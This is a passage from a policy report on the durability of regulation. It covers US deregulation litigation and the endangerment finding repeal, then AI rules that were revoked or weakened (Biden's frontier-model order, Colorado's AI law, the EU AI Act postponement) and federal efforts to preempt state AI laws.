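| Decisions by Democratic-appointed judges or majorities (151) | 16% |

A case counted as a loss if the ruling went mostly against the agency, or if the agency withdrew its action after someone sued. Withdrawals made up 9% of the cases, and without them the success rate would be 26%. The data exclude repeals by Congress, individual decisions not to enforce a rule, and suits that courts dismissed without deciding whether the agency had obeyed the law. Excluding these dismissals probably makes the administration's record look worse, since many of them leave the policy in place.

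EPA's general counsel, Matthew Leopold, and Jeffrey Wood, a former Justice Department official, objected that the Institute recorded a failure whenever a court found any flaw, although courts often find flaws and let a policy take effect anyway. Their complaint about what the word "loss" suggests is reasonable, but if it refers to split decisions, it explains little of the gap, because removing all 17 leaves the rate at 23%. The comparison with 70% is imprecise, however, because the earlier studies drew on databases of court decisions, many of them about how to interpret a statute, whereas Davis Noll studied major policy changes that well-funded opponents had chosen to fight.

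Agencies lost most often because they had exceeded or violated their statutory authority. Poor explanations and skipped public comment also caused many defeats, and such defeats did not become rarer as officials gained experience. This suggests that precise limits in a safety law are more useful than a general duty to be reasonable.

Figures for the second term are less specific to deregulation. A Law360 review of more than 400 lawsuits over all kinds of policy found that the administration had won 83 and lost 150 by January 12, 2026, a success rate of just over 35%, according to Stern. The administration did better when it appealed (Bayles, *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals*, 2026), and the Supreme Court sided with it on more than 75% of emergency requests (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions*, 2026). Emergency orders can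 let a policy run for months before any court decides whether it is lawful.

Some rules have also survived because agencies did less than the president asked. In April 2025 he ordered 11 agencies to put expiry dates on potentially all of their rules under key statutes. Just Security found that only two had responded after a year. One listed 53 largely obsolete rules, and the other listed a narrow set it considered seldom used or duplicative. The White House reported 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation in the administration's first eight months. But Government Executive (2026) reported that George Washington University researchers had concluded that officials "gamed" the method of counting.

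### The endangerment finding

The most important pending case concerns greenhouse gases. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected EPA's refusal to decide whether these gases endanger the public, because EPA's reasons had nothing to do with science. In 2009 EPA found that the gases do endanger the public. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars, and similar findings supported limits on other sources. In February 2026 EPA repealed the finding, along with all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles.

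In its 2025 proposal, EPA argued partly that climate science was too uncertain, relying on a report by five outside scientists recruited by the Energy Department. A federal judge later ruled that the group had violated a law requiring open meetings and balanced membership. According to a summary by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, EPA instead argues in the final repeal that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

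Arguing that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases is riskier than an ordinary repeal, because EPA would have to persuade the Supreme Court to narrow or abandon its 2007 decision in Massachusetts v. EPA. The argument would also achieve more if it succeeded. A later president could reverse a repeal justified by costs, but if the courts agree that EPA lacks authority, no later president could regulate greenhouse gases under the Act until Congress changed it.

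Twenty-four states and many cities and nonprofits have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. They object, among other things, that EPA changed its analysis of futility after public comment had closed, so nobody could respond. In July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days while EPA redid the analysis. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), by a commentator who supports the repeal, called their stated reason trivial and accused them of stalling. They would have a motive to stall, because a president elected in 2028 could drop the repeal before the Supreme Court endorsed its legal theory. But delay also hurts them, since the vehicle standards are gone in the meantime. The case was still pending on November 19, 2026, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

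EPA's position may also help states and cities that want to act alone. Oil companies, supported by the Justice Department, have asked the Supreme Court to stop a lawsuit by Boulder, Colorado, over climate damage, arguing that the Clean Air Act leaves climate regulation to EPA. Chemnick (2026) reports in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* that environmental lawyers see a contradiction in claiming that the Act makes EPA the main climate regulator while EPA says the Act gives it no such power. The Court heard the case in October 2026.

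### Ways round these devices

Congress can avoid all of these requirements through the Congressional Review Act, a fast way to strike down recent rules. Congress does not have to give reasons, the filibuster does not apply, and the Act bars courts from reviewing what Congress does under it. Congress had used the Act successfully only once before 2017, then used it sixteen times in President Trump's first term. In May 2025 it cancelled new efficiency standards for tankless gas water heaters. If the Energy Department had tried to weaken those standards itself, it would have faced the anti-backsliding clause.

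A month later Congress used the same procedure to cancel three of California's waivers, including one for a rule that would have ended most sales of new petrol cars in the state by 2035. The GAO had concluded that the waivers were not "rules" and so fell outside the Act. The Senate's parliamentarian agreed, but the Senate still voted 51–44 to cancel the waiver for the 2035 rule. California and ten other states sued on the day President Trump signed the resolutions. One of the waivers dated from 2023, long before the usual cutoff. But the time limit starts only when an agency submits a rule to Congress, and EPA had never submitted the waiver because it did not consider it a rule. The new administration submitted all three in February 2025. Congress could use the same procedure to cancel other old decisions that agencies never submitted.

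An agency can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. Courts rarely review individual decisions not to prosecute. A nonprofit's analysis found that the government took fewer polluters to court, and settled fewer existing cases, in the first year of the second Trump administration than in the first year of previous administrations (Bloomberg Government, *Federal Enforcement of Polluters Has Dropped Under Trump*, 2026). A published policy of non-enforcement is easier to challenge in court. EPA announced one during the Covid pandemic and ended it after several states sued, though its general counsel said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision.

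Cutting staff and budgets has a similar effect, as it did at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. EPA said in July 2025 that its workforce would fall from 16,155 in January to 12,448. From late 2011, Congress barred the Energy Department from spending money to enforce efficiency standards for light bulbs, but large manufacturers mostly complied because they had already changed their production lines. Staff cuts can also hamper deregulation, since an agency needs economists and lawyers to write a repeal that will survive in court.

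Courts usually rule against agencies that postpone rules, but postponement can still work in practice because a court that finds a delay illegal cannot restore the lost time. In 2017 the Energy Department abandoned a delay of its ceiling-fan standards within about two months, after opponents sued, but litigation often takes much longer. In October 2026 appeals judges were still questioning whether EPA had properly extended deadlines for cutting methane leaks from oil and gas operations (Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*).

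Finally, an administration can stop defending a rule that others have challenged in court. In 2024 a Texas judge struck down an FTC ban on clauses that stop workers from joining competitors, ruling that the commission lacked the power to issue it. The FTC appealed but dropped the appeal after the change of president, so the ban ended without the commission having to justify a repeal. Courts can still uphold a rule that the administration no longer supports. In 2026 an appeals court upheld the Biden administration's tighter limits on soot and refused the Trump administration's request to throw them out (Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*).

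The soot limits survived because they had a sound legal basis, which the FTC's ban, in the judge's view, lacked. These legal requirements therefore give rules more protection when agencies stay within their powers, take public comment and publish a careful analysis, preferably early in a president's term. They don't protect executive orders or voluntary agreements, and Congress can repeal a deadline or an anti-backsliding clause as easily as any other law.

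### What AI laws contain

Few of these devices appear in the main AI safety laws.

| Device | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to give reasons | Rarely relevant, because the main duties are in the statute | EU treaties require reasons for every legal act |
| Anti-backsliding clause | None | Covers the list of high-risk uses |
| Deadlines for officials | Yearly reports from 2027 | Many |
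| Citizen suits | None; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | None; anyone can complain to a national regulator |
| Independent enforcer | Elected attorney general | National regulators must be independent, but the AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Freedom for lower governments to go further | Cities and counties may not add their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models | Very limited |

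New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, also leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and gives private citizens no right to sue.

A clause in the EU AI Act comes closest to the American appliance law. It lets the European Commission remove a use of AI from the high-risk list only if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission does not have to meet this condition when it changes the computing threshold that identifies the most powerful general-purpose models. The clause also binds only the Commission, so it could not stop the Parliament and the member states from postponing the high-risk rules by amending the Act. Deadlines have not been reliable either, since the Commission missed its own February 2026 date for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

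SB 53 needs an anti-backsliding clause and a right for outsiders to sue less than some other laws would, because its duties fall directly on companies. A state agency can recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. A federal law that left an agency to design the tests would be easier to weaken, so it would need both protections much more.

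## AI rules revoked, rewritten or postponed

Most of the evidence so far comes from banking, energy and environmental law, but there is now some from AI rules too. Between January 2025 and July 2026, President Trump revoked an executive order on frontier models, Colorado replaced its AI law before anyone had to comply with it, and the European Union postponed the largest part of its AI Act. The three rules differed in legal form and in whether companies had already begun to comply.

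### Biden's order on frontier models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies, but it also required companies building the most capable models to report to the Commerce Department. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, they had to disclose their plans to train such models, the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave) and their plans to acquire large computing clusters. The requirement applied above 10^26 computing operations, and California later used that threshold in SB 53. The requirement's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and some people objected to this use of the law.

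The Biden White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had started to compel these reports. In September the department proposed a rule to require them regularly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office (Baker McKenzie, *AI tug-of-war*). President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025 (*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025)). Three days later he told his advisers to look for anything done under it that conflicted with his own AI policy (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025)).

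An order like this needs no vote in Congress and no public comment, so a president can issue it quickly and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. A final Commerce rule would have been harder to remove because the new administration would have had to go through the formal repeal process. But Commerce would have needed to finish the rule by about the summer of 2024, less than a year after the order was signed, to put it out of reach of the Congressional Review Act.

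The AI Safety Institute, a small body within the standards agency NIST that tested frontier models, survived the order's revocation because it had a separate legal foundation (The Conference Board, 2025). The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It continued to test models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and later took the announcement down, CIO Dive reported.

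### Voluntary review and informal pressure

The administration changed its position after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. This alarmed some federal officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The White House cancelled the signing when technology executives were already in the building, according to *New AI Executive Order* by Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026). On June 2, President Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

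This is Executive Order 14409, and its text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The process it sets up works like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
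3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their software first.

The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence. It still goes further than Biden's order in one respect, because it covers sharing the models themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that Biden's order required companies to share only test results. The new order is narrower in other respects. For example, a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered.

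Companies have had reasons to cooperate that do not appear in the order. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes a summer of export-control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed. Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model, and the government eventually responded with export controls on Anthropic. There was no agreed standard for how serious such a flaw had to be to justify a response, and one person familiar with the dispute told Axios that having one might have made the controls unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both got the go-ahead from the government before widely releasing their latest models, although the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

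The written framework for these reviews was due on August 1. The administration finished it that month but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

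This system may well constrain companies more than Biden's reporting duty did, because losing the right to export a product is worse for a company than having to file a report. But the system is probably less durable than even an executive order, because officials can stop applying pressure without revoking anything, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. They can't tell whether two companies got the same treatment, or whether the standard has fallen since the last model. A company that thinks the government has treated it unfairly also has little evidence to take to court.

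The government also had few resources for this task. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do its work under the president's AI plan. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that the administration had sidelined and underfunded both CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency. Hiring and training people to carry out a restored policy takes much longer than issuing the order that restores it.

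### Colorado replaces its AI law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was a statute, so undoing it required a vote of the legislature. It dealt with algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. It covered important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but expressed "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies were to comply from February 1, 2026.

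Governor Jared Polis and other Colorado leaders called for changes to the state's AI law as soon as it was enacted, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Several competing bills failed in 2025, and in August the legislature settled for delaying the law's effective date to June 30, 2026. Polis set up a working group in October, and it published a proposal in mid-March 2026.

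On April 9 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it violated free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on topics such as racial justice. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, arguing that a duty to prevent unintended disparities pushes companies to treat people differently by race and sex. According to the law firm Proskauer (2026), this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the president's December 2025 order against such laws.

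Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement by approving an agreement between the parties. The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional, although *Colorado AI law in flux*, a summary by the law firm McDermott (2026), describes this as a federal court blocking the law. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Colorado's attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state has finished its rules, and the docket showed no request by mid-November.

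The legislature introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Duty in the 2024 law | In the 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- |
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Removed |
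| Run a risk-management program and carry out impact assessments | Removed |
| Tell the attorney general about known or foreseeable discrimination | Removed |
| Tell people whenever they are dealing with an AI system | Removed, except for systems used in important decisions |
| Give businesses documentation about the systems they buy | Kept, without the details on evaluation methods and discrimination risks |
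| Tell people that AI will help make a decision about them | Kept |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Kept, in less detail |
| Let people correct their data and ask for a human review | Kept, with review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with AI, so a person rejected by a biased system can still sue. The new law also prevents developers and their customers from using contracts to pass on their own liability for discrimination. But the legislature removed the duty to look for bias beforehand, which was the part that most resembled a safety rule. That duty matters because someone turned down for a job will rarely know how the same system treated thousands of other applicants.

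Enforcement also looks weak. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, though not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets aside $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the attorney general's department will need 0.4 of an extra employee. The April agreement also covers the replacement law, so violations in the law's first weeks or months will probably go unpunished.

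### Why Colorado changed its mind

The timing counts against the lawsuit as the explanation for the replacement. The working group published its proposal more than three weeks before xAI sued, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word, so the suit can't explain which duties the legislature removed. The legislature also passed the bill after the agreement to suspend enforcement had removed the pressure of the June deadline. The suit may have persuaded a few reluctant members, and it explains why the replacement will start without enforcement.

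The governor's opposition probably mattered more. He had opposed the law's approach since the day he signed it, and he appointed the group that redesigned it. Colorado also fits poorly with the research on partisan turnover, because Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in 2024 and still held them in 2026. Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original law and its replacement in the Senate.

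Businesses said that the law would be expensive and that technology companies would avoid Colorado because of it, a concern that Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes. These forecasts may have been right, but no company had yet complied with the law, so its supporters had no record of actual costs to answer them with. The prospect of losing employers is also hard for any state politician to ignore.

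It is also fair to criticise the law as vague, because "reasonable care" gives a small employer little idea of what to do. McDermott notes that even some consumer advocates criticised the law. But lawmakers could have made the duty more precise by listing the tests that would satisfy it, and the replacement has vague phrases too, such as "commercially reasonable" reviews. Poor drafting seems to explain why nearly everyone wanted to amend the law, while cost and the governor's opposition better explain why the amendment removed the main duty.

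Ragusa's point that a pure repeal leaves legislators little to trade helps explain the bill's large majorities. The bill removed the most costly duties but kept the rights that voters could most easily understand. Members could vote for it and say, as its sponsors did in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), that it protected consumers and was reasonable for business.

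### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The largest group of duties covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or performs a safety function in products like medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and show that they comply.

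These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The final law appeared on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the August deadline. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

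The official reason for the delay, given in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards and many of the national authorities that would supervise companies were not ready. Technical standards translate a broad duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into specific steps, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without these standards and authorities in place, applying the duties on time would have cost companies more than legislators had expected.

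Critics, including the digital-rights network EDRi, saw the Omnibus as a rollback of fundamental rights under pressure from industry and the United States. Their objection doesn't refute the official reason, since the standards were late. But companies are allowed to comply without following a standard, and their employees hold many of the seats on the committees that write the standards. If late standards always lead to a later deadline, companies that dislike the duties have little reason to hurry the committees.

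The Omnibus also makes changes that the missing standards don't explain. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. It takes machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write similar requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Since February 2025, companies had also had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support staff in learning about it, and need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

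The postponement will permanently exempt some systems. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its developer later makes significant changes to its design. If a company starts selling a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027, it can keep selling that program without meeting the duties as long as the design does not change significantly. Under the old date, it would have had to comply before the first sale. AI products change often, so many of these exemptions may not last. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

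Other changes made the Act stricter. The Omnibus bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the developer intends this use or has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. These bans took effect on December 2, 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and the power to inspect premises and impose daily penalties. The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not suspend or delay the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

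### The application date

None of the duties that Colorado removed or the EU postponed had started to apply. Similarly, regulators never adopted Dodd-Frank's rule on bankers' pay, so no bank ever had to obey it. A long gap between passing a law and applying it could weaken the law in several ways.

A long delay before a law takes effect gives opponents time to change it. Colorado's legislature took up changes to its AI law in three sessions, two in 2025 and one in 2026, and opponents needed to win in only one of them. If a law takes effect within six months, opponents may not get a session to change it before companies have to comply.

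A long gap before a rule takes effect also means that few companies have yet paid to comply, so repeal would still save most of them the full cost. The predicted costs also haven't been tested in practice, so an alarming forecast is hard to disprove.

Postponement can also lead to more postponement. Suppose a company could prepare early for $10 million, or wait and, if the deadline holds, prepare in a rush for $16 million. If it thinks the chance of the deadline holding is *p*, waiting costs $16 million × *p* on average, so preparing early is cheaper only if *p* is above 62.5%. One postponement could easily push the company's estimate below that level. It then waits, and when the new deadline approaches, it can truthfully tell legislators that it isn't ready. A supervisory authority deciding when to hire staff faces a similar choice.

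### Were the postponed duties simply worse?

Perhaps the postponed duties were broader or worse drafted, and would have been postponed whatever their start dates. Legislators give companies more time to prepare for difficult duties, so a long gap before a duty takes effect may reflect its difficulty and have little effect of its own. Comparing duties within one law helps, because they all faced the same political conditions.

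| Obligation | Original gap before it applied | Did it apply before the change? | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU bans on certain practices | 6 months | Yes | Kept, with two more added |
| EU duty on staff knowledge of AI | 6 months | Yes | Diluted |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 12 months | Yes | Kept |
| EU duty to mark AI-generated content | 24 months | No | Kept, with 4 extra months for existing systems |
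| EU high-risk duties, listed uses | 24 months | No | Postponed by 16 months |
| EU high-risk duties, products | 36 months | No | Postponed by 12 months |
| Colorado duty to prevent discrimination | 20 months | No | Removed |
| US reporting under Order 14110 | About 3 months for the first reports | Partly | Revoked |

Some of this pattern is true by definition, since legislators can't postpone a duty that already applies. They would have to suspend it, which is more conspicuous. A fairer comparison would include every duty that was postponed, weakened or removed, and the duty on staff knowledge of AI is then a clear counterexample to the application-date argument. Legislators weakened it after it had applied for more than a year. The rival explanation would predict this, since the duty was also about the broadest in the Act, covering every business that develops or uses AI in its work.

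The duty to mark AI-generated content is another exception. It was only days from applying when the Omnibus appeared, and its lead time had been as long as that for the listed high-risk uses, but new systems still had to comply on time. Marking an image as artificial is a fairly narrow technical task. Legislators seem to have considered whether companies could realistically comply by August, as well as whether any already had.

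The general-purpose duties fit the application-date argument better. In July 2025, executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of both these duties and the high-risk ones. The Commission let the general-purpose duties start on time the next month, but in November it proposed delaying the high-risk duties. By the time the Omnibus passed, model developers had spent almost a year under their duties, and many had signed the code of practice. But the general-purpose duties also affect far fewer companies than the high-risk ones and depend less on the missing standards, so even this comparison doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

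The same comparison fits poorly with the simplest version of Olson's argument. A handful of model developers should find it easier to organise than the thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers that the high-risk rules affect, yet the developers' duties survived. One possible reason is that the larger group already had trade associations and could speak for small businesses and for factories in every member state.

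Biden's order is a problem for both explanations. Its reporting duty applied to a few companies, had a precise threshold and had already taken effect, but it still ended in a day. The companies had not invested much in filing reports, and even a large investment would have given them no say in the revocation. When one person can revoke a rule, its legal form seems to matter more than the date it starts to apply.

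These duties probably attracted so many opponents because they were broad and poorly drafted. The opponents could succeed with so little loss to anyone who had complied because of the long delay before the duties applied. That delay is easier to change than the breadth and drafting. Legislators could apply the simplest duties, such as keeping records or reporting serious accidents, within months and allow more time only for duties that depend on technical standards.

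For those duties, the law could also specify what happens if the standards are late. The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk duties some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. The final law uses fixed dates, which gives companies more certainty but leaves the same problem if the standards are late again. A better rule might require companies to comply by any reasonable method until a standard exists, and to publish the method they chose. Some would choose badly, but by the deadline there would be companies that had invested in complying, and legislators would have some evidence of what compliance costs.

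## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Colorado's legislature weakened its own AI law, but Congress could have overridden that law and every similar one at once. Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly sought this kind of preemption since 2025. By early December 2026 they had not displaced any state AI law, and the main frontier AI bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

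### Floors and ceilings

Preemption is express when a federal statute names the kinds of state law it displaces. Even if the statute doesn't mention state law, a court may find preemption implied because Congress regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

A federal law can set either a floor or a ceiling for state rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require more. Federal law on medical devices is closer to a ceiling, because it generally bars states from adding safety requirements to those that federal regulators impose.

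Courts sometimes treat what appears to be a federal minimum standard as a limit on what states can require. After the Department of Transportation lost the airbag case in 1983, it let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while they introduced airbags gradually. A driver injured in a 1987 Honda without an airbag later sued the company. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected her claim 5–4 because it would have taken away a choice that the department had deliberately given carmakers. The Court ruled this way even though the statute expressly preserved ordinary liability. A federal AI law that let developers choose their own safety tests could similarly block a state from requiring a particular test.

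### One vote against many legislatures

Suppose five states have AI safety laws, and companies have a 20% chance of persuading each legislature to repeal its own. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five laws are repealed is about 1 in 3,000 (0.2^5). If the companies had the same 20% chance of persuading Congress to preempt the state laws, they would have a 20% chance of removing all five, and would need to lobby only Congress.

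State laws can preserve safety rules when the federal government retreats. Developers usually sell the same model throughout the country, so a law in one large state can change how they treat users in every state. President Trump revoked Biden's order on frontier models in January 2025, but this did not prevent states from passing their own laws. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill shortly before June 2026, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

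### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, with no federal safety rules in exchange. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that state regulation would hold back the market. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

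Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. This weakened the ban, since a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, agreed to a five-year version with exemptions but then moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

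That vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. Senate procedure also made the moratorium easier to reject, since senators could vote on it separately and still pass the tax cuts. By contrast, House Republicans who wanted to save clean energy credits had to vote for or against the entire bill.

### The defence bill and the executive order

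That November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders hoped to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, so members often try to attach unrelated proposals to it. President Trump supported the ban and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". But the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, where Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the proposal "a poison pill", and Congress left the ban out.

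On December 11, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to achieve by litigation and funding what Congress had refused to do by statute. It had two main levers, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026):

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws.
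- States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to certain federal broadband funds, namely those not meant for building networks.

The order also directed the FTC to explain when federal consumer law displaces state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

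None of this repealed a state AI law. The order could only make those laws more expensive to keep, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. States that feared a lawsuit or needed the broadband money may have passed weaker laws than they otherwise would have, but that effect is hard to measure.

### Can a president or an agency do this alone?

The US Constitution places itself, federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law. It does not include a president's orders, so an order can displace state law only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president that power. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that he could not impose this on Texas without action by Congress. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy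 group EPIC, has likewise argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state AI laws.

Federal agencies can override state law when Congress has given them that power. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted those banks from many state laws against predatory lending. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court agreed that federal banking law also shielded the banks' mortgage subsidiaries from state supervision. After the mortgage market collapsed, Congress limited this kind of preemption in the Dodd-Frank Act.

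The FTC has no comparable statute for AI, so it relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It argues that a state law requiring a developer to distort a model's accurate answers would force the developer to deceive its users. Because the developer could not obey both laws, the federal one would prevail. If a state law did this, a court might well agree, and the FTC would need no new power. But a developer could usually avoid deception by telling users that it had adjusted the answers. The argument also does not obviously apply to laws that require companies to publish safety plans or report accidents.

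The FTC's announcement is also weak because it is a policy statement, which does not have the force of law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a statement by the Food and Drug Administration that its labelling rules displaced lawsuits under state law, partly because the agency had not given states a chance to comment on it. The FTC, by contrast, has asked for comments, and EPIC replied that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

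The task force doesn't need preemption if it can show that a state law violates the Constitution, as the Justice Department argued in Colorado. It could claim that the law unduly burdens interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A court is therefore unlikely to strike down an AI law merely because most of its costs fall outside the state.

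Congress can attach clear conditions to grants, as it did when it reduced highway money for states with a drinking age below 21, but presidents generally can't add conditions that Congress did not authorise. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled on this ground against the first Trump administration, which had threatened to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The law is less clear for broadband grants, because Congress gave the Commerce Department some discretion over how states use leftover funds.

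These precedents mostly favour the states, but by late November 2026 no court had applied them to the new legal theories about AI. Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC would get a ruling before Congress passed a statute.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, two members of the House proposed replacing state AI laws with federal ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had favoured stronger oversight of AI and said that Anthropic's Mythos announcement persuaded her to work on a bill with him. Their discussion draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

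In return, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frontier safety frameworks, report safety incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. Developers that violated the safety requirements would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, up from $15 million.

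Supporters and critics disagreed about how many state laws the draft would displace. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standard, and laws on how people use AI would survive. But Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

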